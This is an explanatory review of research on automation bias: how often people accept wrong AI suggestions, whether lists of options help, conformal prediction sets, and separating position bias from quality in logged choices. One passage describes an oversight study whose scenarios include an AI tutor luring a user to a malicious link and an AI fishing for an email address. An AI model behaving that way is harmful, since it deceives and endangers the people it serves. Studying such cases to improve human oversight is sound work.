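Finally, the agent was explicitly told to take a side, and an ordinary agent might discuss both sides more readily. How much this matters depends on the agent. An agent that picks the same options in 91% of runs clearly has preferences of its own, but the trial doesn't show how hard it would argue for them without being told to.

### Hearing both sides

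Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also want tools to make decision points visible during the work, and analysts to state their assumptions deliberately. The trial didn't test any of these changes.

The results give some reason to expect that giving users the arguments for both options would help more than asking for their view first. People who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent's effect on them was 53 points, compared with 72 points over all the analytical decisions, and even that difference may exist only because people who took a side first cared more about the question. Giving both arguments addresses the problem more directly, since the agent's influence seems to have come from presenting only one. Turner thinks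 users could arrange this themselves with a standing instruction that the agent make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

Organisations tend to treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence that someone exercised independent judgment. The researchers also suggest that teams decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment, and set aside time for them. At Greenfields, the analyst and the board could agree on how to weight the farms before anyone opens the agent.

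## How often do people accept an AI suggestion that is wrong?

The farm trial had no wrong options, so it couldn't show how often people accept wrong suggestions. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers, such as checking a figure against a table. Most studies that use such tasks show people one suggestion to accept or correct, so we can only infer from them how people choose from a list. People who accept a wrong suggestion on its own may well accept it as the favoured option among several, but the alternatives might also help them notice the mistake.

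The published rates run from 7% to well over 66%, partly because researchers divide by different things.

### Two thirds of the wrong labels

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise credits something specific the student did, especially effort, so "good job" doesn't qualify. For some examples, participants saw a yes-or-no label from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers arranged the examples so that the label was right on 16 of every 20.

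The tutors accepted 66.0% of the wrong labels and the lay participants accepted 75.5%. Most of this agreement with the AI's mistakes would have happened without the labels, because examples that fool GPT-4 also tend to fool people. When participants judged such examples without a label, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 51.6% of the time and the lay participants 53.6%. The label therefore added about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay participants.

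Other studies allow the same comparison. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured how well people spotted defects in video games with and without an AI's verdict. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people checked AI outputs for problems such as factual errors and unsafe actions, and some of them saw an AI's list of candidate answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked about small visual details in films and supplied wrong answers from an AI. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong.

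| People and task | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors judging praise | 48.4% | 34.0% |
| Lay participants judging praise | 46.4% | 24.5% |
| Testers looking for defects in games | 32.2% | 20.3% |
| Raters checking AI outputs, with a list of candidates | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People answering film questions, with no money at stake | 27% | 7% |

The drop is between 12 and 22 points in every row, which is fairly consistent for such different tasks. The row on AI outputs is the least reliable because it uses the combined verdicts of groups of raters and an observational comparison. People also did badly without the AI, and a reviewer who would catch only a third of these mistakes alone is a weak safeguard even without automation bias.

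The tutors had a lower overreliance rate, but they also rejected more of the right labels, 20.6% compared with 13.4% for lay participants. As a result, they scored lower overall with the label, 70.3% compared with 74.2%. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every label.

The tutors weren't much better than lay participants at telling right labels from wrong ones. They accepted 79% of the right labels and 66% of the wrong ones, a gap of 13 points, compared with 11 for lay participants. They mostly differed by accepting fewer labels overall. Their training hadn't made them better at the task either, since they scored 69.6% without the AI and the lay participants scored 71.4%. The study is therefore better evidence about people who think of themselves as experts than about people who know more.

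### Seven per cent of what?

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts dropped a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 7% of the estimates they made with the AI (38 of 560). That total includes the many cases in which the AI's advice was good, so the 7% is less reassuring next to the 66% than it looks. An estimate counted among the 38 only if the expert, working alone, had put the share of tumour cells on the correct side of 25% (the minimum for one kind of genetic test), then saw an AI estimate on the wrong side and switched to that side.

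An overreliance rate would divide by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong. If there were 140 of those, for example, the 38 reversals would be 27% of them, and the overreliance rate would be higher still because it also includes experts who were wrong both times. The 7% is comparable only with rates from other studies that count reversals the same way. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review that found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields.

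The experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 cases, and the AI was right in 29 of them. Some of the 38 harmful switches might have happened without the AI's advice. The experts made their two estimates two weeks apart, and estimates of tumour cells are notoriously variable, so someone who said 24% the first time could easily have said 27% the second time anyway. A control group that made both estimates without AI advice would have shown how often this happens.

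The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. The number of harmful reversals was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280. In those reversals, the experts' estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (an average of 27.8 percentage points) than without it (19.4). With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

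There is better evidence that experts rely on the AI more when hurried. By a measure similar to the weight of advice, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). More experienced experts relied on it less, by about 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale from under five years in the field to over 15. But this measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad, so it can't show whether the experienced experts were better at spotting the AI's mistakes or, like the tutors, were just harder to persuade.

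### When correcting takes work

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while correcting it takes longer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference matters by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and said whether the figure suggested for each was right.

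The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. Some people had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to type in a replacement when they rejected a figure accepted more of the wrong figures, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who could reject a figure without replacing it, perhaps because some people in the second group rejected figures on a vague suspicion. The extra effort therefore increased overreliance without making the final data any worse. This may not hold when people reject an entire option list, which can take far more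 effort than typing a number because they may have to do the whole task by hand.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered a great deal:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of people who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, such as two digits confused | 18% |
| Copied from the wrong year or category | about 23% |
| Broke the rules about which figures count | 69% |

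Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the 69% quite likely includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The results for one table support this explanation. The AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing about two ways to account for emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people got it right. The rest rejected a correct suggestion, so their mistake can hardly be deference. People who don't understand a problem will look too suspicious of the AI when it is right, as they did here, and too trusting when it is wrong.

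Beck and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else they measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found a similar correlation in a medical classification task, where people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also trusted AI for health care more (r = 0.35).

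However, scepticism was bound to do well in Beck's experiment, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven tables that counted towards the score. Suppose sceptics reject ten more of every hundred wrong suggestions than other people do, but also ten more of every hundred right ones. They will score higher only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. In the tutoring study, where the AI was right 80% of the time, the more trusting group scored higher. Sceptics hired to review a good AI's work would catch more of its mistakes, but might well lower the overall accuracy.

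People who spent longer on Beck's task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. This might mean taking time helps people find errors, or that suspicious people take longer.

### An AI's mistake and a colleague's

Comparing people with and without an AI suggestion doesn't show whether they defer to AI in particular, because a colleague's wrong suggestion might mislead them just as often. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, addressed this by changing only the stated source of the suggestion. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and said that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The mark was always wrong. In half of the versions the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and in the others had one right and deserved 2. The teachers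 received a checklist showing which answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 when they thought a colleague had given the harsh one. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the results support.

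A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been three points off. Even when the mark came from a colleague, teachers corrected only about half of that error on average, although they had a checklist that practically gave the answer. They corrected somewhat less when the mark was labeled as the AI's. Real grading is harder and more ambiguous, which could lead teachers either to rely more on the AI or to trust their own judgment more.

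The effect of the label was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, though Beck and colleagues also found that people aged 35 and over accepted fewer wrong figures than younger people. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers considered the AI able and responsible, and so let its harsh marks stand. That explanation is shaky, since the teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's.

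The result can be reconciled with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described this tendency in a 2015 paper and found it even when the algorithm was better than the human alternative. The Greek teachers saw only one mark, so they had no track record to react to. People might trust a machine at first, then lose more trust in it than they would in a colleague when it makes a mistake.

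Beck's experiment partly tests this idea, because some people saw three wrong suggestions at the start. If these put people off the AI, they should have rejected more suggestions in the remaining seven tables than other people did, but there was no meaningful difference. This may be because people are only put off by errors they notice, and they miss some. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial with heart sounds in which only 12.5% of physicians volunteered that a failing AI had got worse. Another possible explanation is that the AI was wrong on most of the later tables for everyone, so a good first impression wouldn't have lasted long.

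The best evidence that experts can trust AI too little, the opposite of automation bias, comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online also responded too weakly to AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, but that they put in less effort when the AI was confident.

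People can give an AI too little weight on average and still accept many of its mistakes. The tutors did both. They rejected a fifth of the correct labels and lost more by doing so than they gained from their caution about the wrong ones.

People can leave an AI's mistake unchallenged without adopting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI's scores for teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. But when they could revise their own ratings, they changed only 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. They may have left many of the AI's scores unchallenged because they were content with their own.

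### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes people should reject all of an AI's suggestions even if they have no better answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied a similar situation in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI model would make up wrong answers.

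People declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 8% with it. In most of the experiments they had to request the AI's answer, but in the last one it appeared automatically. The table gives the results of that last experiment, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
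|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With the AI, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%, so many people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. The AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people rated theirs at about 76 out of 100 with AI and about 30 without it.

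When money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. These incentives helped a little. People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, for example on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they answered more questions correctly when AI was available. They said "I don't know" slightly more often in the two experiments that repeated the payment rule with every question, but not in the one that explained it only at the start.

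Even so, people who saw the AI's answers would have lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about four cents for people without AI. Saying "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing. These payments had some effect while Beck's bonus failed, perhaps because the bonus went only to the top 10% and carried no penalty for mistakes.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Several leading models often got most of the questions right when the researchers tested them, so someone who had used such models before had reason to expect a good answer. The experiments tested how people respond to an AI that is much worse than it seems, so they don't show how often people would stop saying "I don't know" with an AI that is usually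 right, which Marcoccia and colleagues list as an open question.

Choosing "none of these" from a list is like answering "I don't know" to a question. If one wrong answer on the screen can cut the share of people who say "I don't know" from 35% to 1%, people will probably also be reluctant to reject three wrong answers. A list gives them more chances to find something plausible. But options that contradict each other might remind people that the AI is unsure, which a single confident answer doesn't do. A programmer choosing between three bad fixes can also test them by running the code, unlike someone guessing the colour of a turtle.

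*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* is one of the few studies in which people saw a list. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* that the study covered 416 people and 35,613 judgments, and that overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without AI, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. The assistants helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

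Sometimes the AI's top candidate was wrong and another candidate on the list was right. When people picked from the list in these cases, they chose the right candidate only 11% of the time in one task and 16% in another. The wrong answer that the AI ranked first probably looked best to them too. They weren't deferring to the ranking, because they couldn't see it.

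## Does showing several options instead of one lead to better decisions?

Several suggestions might prompt people to look for the differences between them, while a single suggestion gives people little to compare it with. People also can't choose a right answer unless it's on the list. A longer list is more likely to include one, but it adds less if its options tend to be wrong in the same cases.

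### Four chances or one

Suppose an AI writes four fixes for a bug, and each has a 60% chance of being acceptable. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are unacceptable is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one is acceptable is about 97%. If all four rest on the same understanding of the bug, they are right or wrong together, and that chance is only 60%.

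A programmer who always takes the first fix gets an acceptable one 60% of the time either way. The 97% is a ceiling, and getting near it takes judgment. If the programmer notices half of the bad first fixes and then always finds a good one when the list has one, the success rate is 79% with independent errors. It stays at 60% with a shared error because the other three fixes are bad too, although the programmer can still reject them all.

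Different AI models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other. These rates were roughly double the baseline or more. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, so additional answers from the same family of models may add very little to the first. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so progress in AI won't necessarily make lists of AI-generated options more varied.

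In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so a list of all 15 answers would almost always have included the right one. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 95% of the time. In this study, the majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On about one question in seven, some model had the right answer and the majority didn't. To answer those questions correctly, a person choosing from the list would have to side with the minority, and would probably need to know some Colombian law.

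Forecasts show a similar overlap. Across 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Consulting all three was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

This weakens the case for tools like Cursor's that send one task to several models. Code can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so models may make the same mistake less often when coding. But when three models produce the same fix, their agreement is weaker evidence that the fix is correct than it seems.

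### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

A list that always has three options is too long when the AI is nearly certain and may be too short when it isn't. The length of a prediction set can vary from case to case. It is a list of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, usually by a method called conformal prediction. The method needs a model that gives each label a probability, along with calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the model didn't train on.

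1. For each calibration case, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability. Suppose nine cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Choose how often the list should contain the right label, which statisticians call its coverage. Suppose it is 80%.
3. Multiply the coverage by the number of scores plus one, and round up if necessary. Here that gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, as the threshold.
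4. For each new case, list every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. A score of 0.70 or less means a probability of at least 0.30.

Here is what that rule does with three new cases, each with four possible labels.

| Probabilities from the model | Labels on the list |
|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | One |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | Two |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | None |

An empty list is a valid warning that the model's output doesn't indicate which label is right, even though it looks like a bug. Designers can then let the person choose from all the labels.

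The method works because the true label of the new case also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the right label is on the list 80% of the time. The main attraction of the method is that this holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model tends to produce longer lists.

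Nine cases aren't enough to guarantee 95%, though. The third step would give 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the list would have to include every label to be safe.

The promise also holds only on average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that researchers sometimes misread it as a statement about an individual case, even in published work. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients have common rashes and 20% have rare ones. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 90% of the common rashes and 40% of the rare ones, its overall coverage is 80%, as promised, but for a rare rash it is more likely to omit the right diagnosis than to include it. If the clinic starts seeing a different mix of patients, coverage may fall below 80% even on average.

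### Three tasks, 450 people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of varying length help people more than lists of fixed length. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each combination. People got either no help, the AI's three most probable labels, or a conformal set, which varies in length. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task. People knew this figure and could choose a label that wasn't listed.

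| Task | AI's top label right | Average length of conformal list | Three labels compared with no help | Conformal list compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects photographed from odd angles | 83% | 1.7 | No clear difference | Better |
| Naming the emotion in Reddit comments | 67% | 2.5 | Better | Better |
| Classifying names in Wikipedia sentences | 91% | 1.8 | Better | Better |

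The advantage of conformal lists over fixed ones was statistically significant in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), but it wasn't huge. On the Reddit comments, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three labels, although both kinds of list contained the right emotion more than 90% of the time. Far more errors came from people choosing the wrong emotion when the right one was listed than from lists that left it out. The AI alone was more accurate than people with either kind of list on two of the three tasks. On the third, recognising objects, people were more accurate than the AI even without help.

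These results are weaker support for showing several options than they seem, because much of the benefit came from showing only one label when the AI was confident. Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues changed the procedure for the Reddit comments so that the average list grew from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had just one label.

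People with conformal lists also tended to do worse than people without help on objects the AI was bad at recognising, such as bandages, batteries and buckets.

None of the 450 people saw only the AI's top label, so the experiment can't show whether several options are better than one. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label images with no help, with the AI's top label, with its top ten labels, or with a conformal set. The top label and the top ten came with the AI's probabilities.

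On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than people with one label or ten, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which made the AI much less accurate. This is probably because alternatives are worth reading only if the top label has a fair chance of being wrong. Short sets helped most on these images.

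Set length was a bigger problem than in the other experiment because there were about 1,000 possible labels instead of ten or twenty. Although the AI was highly accurate on undistorted images, about 5% of those images produced sets of more than 100 labels. Sets that long may still meet the statistical guarantee, but people won't want to read them.

### Taking away the other choices

People in both of those experiments could ignore the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort noisy images into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. People had to choose from a conformal set in the strict version, but could also click "Other" and pick any category in the lenient one.

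The extra freedom made people less accurate at every level of coverage that was otherwise worth using. The strict version guarantees a mistake whenever the right category is missing, but the lenient version lets people reject lists that contain it. Suppose the list contains the right category for 95 of 100 images. Leaving the list can then help on only five images. If people leave it on four images they would otherwise have classified correctly, they must get four of those five right just to match the strict version's accuracy. That's hard, partly because images that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

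Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result in a similar way. In the lenient version, they found fewer cases in which the list omitted the right answer and people chose it anyway than cases in which the list included the right answer and people still got it wrong. But some of those errors must have come from people who chose a wrong category from the list, which can also happen in the strict version. The count therefore exaggerates the harm done by choosing outside the list. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence of that harm.

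Limiting people's options can also help when they make a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI rated each possible move, and players could choose only moves rated within a set margin of the best one. The researchers could vary the margin, from allowing every move to allowing only the top-rated one. With a well-chosen margin, people scored about 30% higher than people playing freely and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone.

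The 2% gain is the more interesting figure because it shows the effect of offering several options instead of one. A person allowed only the AI's top move would get the same score as the AI playing alone, and people offered several moves did better than that. The gain is small, but many studies of people working with AI find none.

Conformal sets aren't always the best lists to restrict people to. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give a counterexample that can be described as a doctor choosing among three diseases. The AI correctly gives them probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The doctor never confuses the second disease with the third, but 40% of the time mistakes either one for the first, and can only guess when the patient has the first. With all three on the list, the doctor is right 49% of the time. With only the second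 and third, the doctor is right whenever the patient has one of those, which is 60% of the time. Conformal prediction would never produce that list, because it adds diseases in order of probability.

The list with the best average accuracy therefore leaves out the most likely disease, which guarantees a wrong diagnosis for the 40% of patients who have it. This is a good reason not to judge these systems by average accuracy alone. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study a related harm, where a person who would have been right alone can fail because the list excludes the right answer. They offer a way to keep the frequency of this harm below a chosen limit, but they found a trade-off between less harm and higher accuracy in data from two experiments.

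Restricting people to the AI's list of options is a reasonable way to get more images sorted correctly, but a bad way to oversee the AI. A doctor who can't add a disease to the list can't correct the AI when it misses one, and nobody reading the records afterwards will see that the doctor disagreed.

### What should a doctor do with the list?

Even a doctor who is free to ignore a prediction set may not know how to use it. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use one is undefined, because the set doesn't indicate which of its labels are more likely.

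Suppose half of a doctor's patients with a certain symptom have disease A, a third have B and a sixth have C. For one patient, a system with 95% coverage lists only B and C. The doctor could still consider B twice as likely as C, which gives 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. The doctor could treat B and C as equally likely and ignore A. Or the doctor could make a diagnosis first and then check whether it's on the list, as some people in Zhang's experiment did with their image labels.

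None of these is clearly right. The first looks the most careful, but it requires applying the average coverage to this particular patient and assuming that the list gives no information about B and C except that one of them is probably the answer. The problem would be much simpler if the doctor had accurate probabilities instead of a list, because the doctor could then weight the harm of each mistake by its probability and choose the treatment with the lowest expected harm.

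Theorists have a clearer answer for people who want to limit worst-case harm. They should choose the action whose worst outcome, across all the labels on the list, is least bad. If the list contains psoriasis and melanoma, for example, that probably means investigating for melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops this approach by working out the best decision rule and the best sets to use with it under the least favourable conditions the coverage guarantee allows.

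This helps cautious decision-makers, but it doesn't answer the most practical part of the critique. Organisations usually keep an expert involved because the expert may know something the model doesn't, such as how the patient looked or what the patient said. For an expert with that knowledge, the model's 95% is no longer the right probability. An expert without it might do best to let the model decide. The people in Cresswell's experiment did benefit from prediction sets without any theory of how to use them, and Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that the sets are useless. But without such a theory, it's hard to train doctors to use them well.

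### Two suggestions on the hardest questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether people and an AI together do better than either alone (human-AI complementarity). Their tests covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The AI model (GPT-5-mini) answered 68.9% of 952 test questions correctly, while the majority answer of a few people working without its suggestions was right on 49.9%.

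The researchers tried sending questions to people only when the AI was unsure. The best version raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. Showing people two of the AI's suggestions with explanations didn't raise overall accuracy any further. There was little room for improvement because people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were.

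The two suggestions did help people themselves. Xu and colleagues showed the suggestions only on questions where the AI had low confidence. The table gives individual people's accuracy on the 122 low-confidence questions used for testing.

| Questions | People alone | People with two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
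| All (122) | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions, roughly the same as people who saw two suggestions. Xu and colleagues consider this overreliance because the suggestions clearly helped only when the AI was right (p = 0.006, compared with 0.213 when it was wrong).

That seems a bit harsh, because AI advice cut people's accuracy by 12 to 22 points in other studies when the AI was wrong, and this study found no sign of a fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. Accuracy had less room to fall on these questions, since people got only 19% of them right alone, but the second suggestion may also have protected them. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because one of the two suggestions was right. More than half of their correct answers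 on these questions came from adopting a suggestion.

However, people who rejected the suggestions were right more often (28.9%), possibly because they already knew the answer.

The researchers also read individual questions to see when the suggestions changed the majority's answer. On 24 questions, people adopted a correct suggestion that the majority would otherwise have missed. On 15, both suggestions were wrong and led people away from the correct answer, which the majority had found without help. The suggestions tended to help when they were easy to check, such as when they pointed readers to the relevant part of a long story. They did harm on tedious questions, where people accepted a suggestion instead of doing the work.

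Xu and colleagues also tried an alternative to listing answers, in which the AI broke each question into smaller ones and people helped only with those where its confidence was low. This worked for some factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, but the judging AI produced ten questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. People who read whole conversations were quite good at noticing familiar tricks, such as an AI trying to get someone's email address, while the judging AI was better at spotting technical threats.

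### Longer answers

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one right answer that fits in a few words. People now ask AI models for legal memos, data analyses and changes to thousands of lines of code, and it's unclear how much of the evidence applies to these tasks. Most people need over 20 minutes to read three 2,000-word memos, compared with a second or two for three labels.

Conformal prediction is also hard to apply to memos. The version in these experiments needs a fixed set of possible labels and calibration cases with known right answers, and memo writing has neither. A company could treat the memos its staff chose in the past as the right answers, but then the guarantee would be that the list contains the memo people would choose, which isn't necessarily a good one.

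*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people several written responses at once. It found no significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike they considered the system, and it wasn't designed to measure whether they made better decisions. Some people compared the responses and treated consistency as a kind of verification. This is sensible if errors are independent, but it would often have misled someone reading the legal models' answers. One participant thought disagreement between responses showed that the system was *more* knowledgeable, so disagreement doesn't reliably make people more cautious.

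Evidence on experts is also limited because the large experiments mostly recruited members of the public online, who had little special knowledge to add to the AI's. A lawyer comparing three memos might notice that all three omit a relevant precedent, and wouldn't have to choose any of them as written.

When the options are long answers, people can also combine them into something better than any single option. Suppose three memos each contain one serious mistake, in different places. A lawyer who compares them will find three points on which one memo disagrees with the other two, and can write a correct memo by resolving each disagreement. But if all three memos make the same mistake, comparing them gives the lawyer no reason to check that point.

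## What can logged choices tell us about a model's ranking?

Suppose a coding assistant lists three possible fixes for a bug, starting with the one it rates highest, and its logs show that programmers choose the first fix 80% of the time. This doesn't establish that the ranking is good, because the logs would look the same if the ranking were mediocre and programmers usually took whatever came first.

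Collecting more logs of the same kind won't help. If the assistant always puts the fix it ranks highest at the top, a million more choices will only confirm the 80% figure. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data. To tell them apart, the company needs records in which an option's place on the list sometimes changes while its content stays the same.

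### Both ways round

Suppose a tool drafts two replies to an email, A and B, and shows them to different people in different orders. When A comes first, 70% of people choose A. When B comes first, 55% choose B, so 45% choose A. People choose each draft more often when it comes first, but they choose A more often overall.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise choices, can separate the two effects. It gives each option a strength score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one option beats the other. (The odds of a 70% chance are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85.) The analyst only has to add a bonus for the option that comes first:

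A first: quality difference + first-place bonus = 0.85

B first: quality difference − first-place bonus = −0.20

Solving these gives a quality difference of 0.32 and a first-place bonus of 0.52. A would win 58% of the time if position had no effect, and the draft placed first would win 63% of the time if the two were equally good. So position matters more here than the difference in quality.

If the tool had always listed A first, the analyst would know only that the two numbers add up to 0.85, which is true of every row in this table.

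| Quality difference | First-place bonus | A's share when first | A's share with no position effect | A's share when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.32 | 0.52 | 70% | 58% | 45% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| −0.50 | 1.35 | 70% | 38% | 14% |

In the last row, A is the worse draft, although 70% of people choose it.

Swapping the order still takes a fair amount of data. With 100 choices in each order, the 95% confidence interval for A's share without a position effect is about 51% to 65%, so 200 choices are barely enough to show that A is better.

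The calculation also assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair. A constant bonus in log-odds matters most in close calls. For example, a draft that would win 90% of the time without a position effect would win 94% in first place and 84% in second, a gap of 10 points instead of 25. A constant bonus seems plausible, but people might rely on the order more when the options are long or technical, so an analyst with enough data should estimate the bonus separately for each kind of task.

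### Longer lists

With longer lists, the tool doesn't have to show the options in every order. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a popular family of models for predicting clicks on search results, which also add a score for content to a score for position. They show that swapping results between positions is enough if the swaps connect all the positions, even indirectly. For example, if some results move between first and second place and others between second and third, the analyst can work out how first place compares with third.

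If results only move between first and second place, or between third and fourth, the analyst can't compare quality between the top and bottom halves of the list. The analyst could raise the estimated quality of everything in the bottom half by any amount and lower the estimated bonus for those positions to match without changing the predictions.

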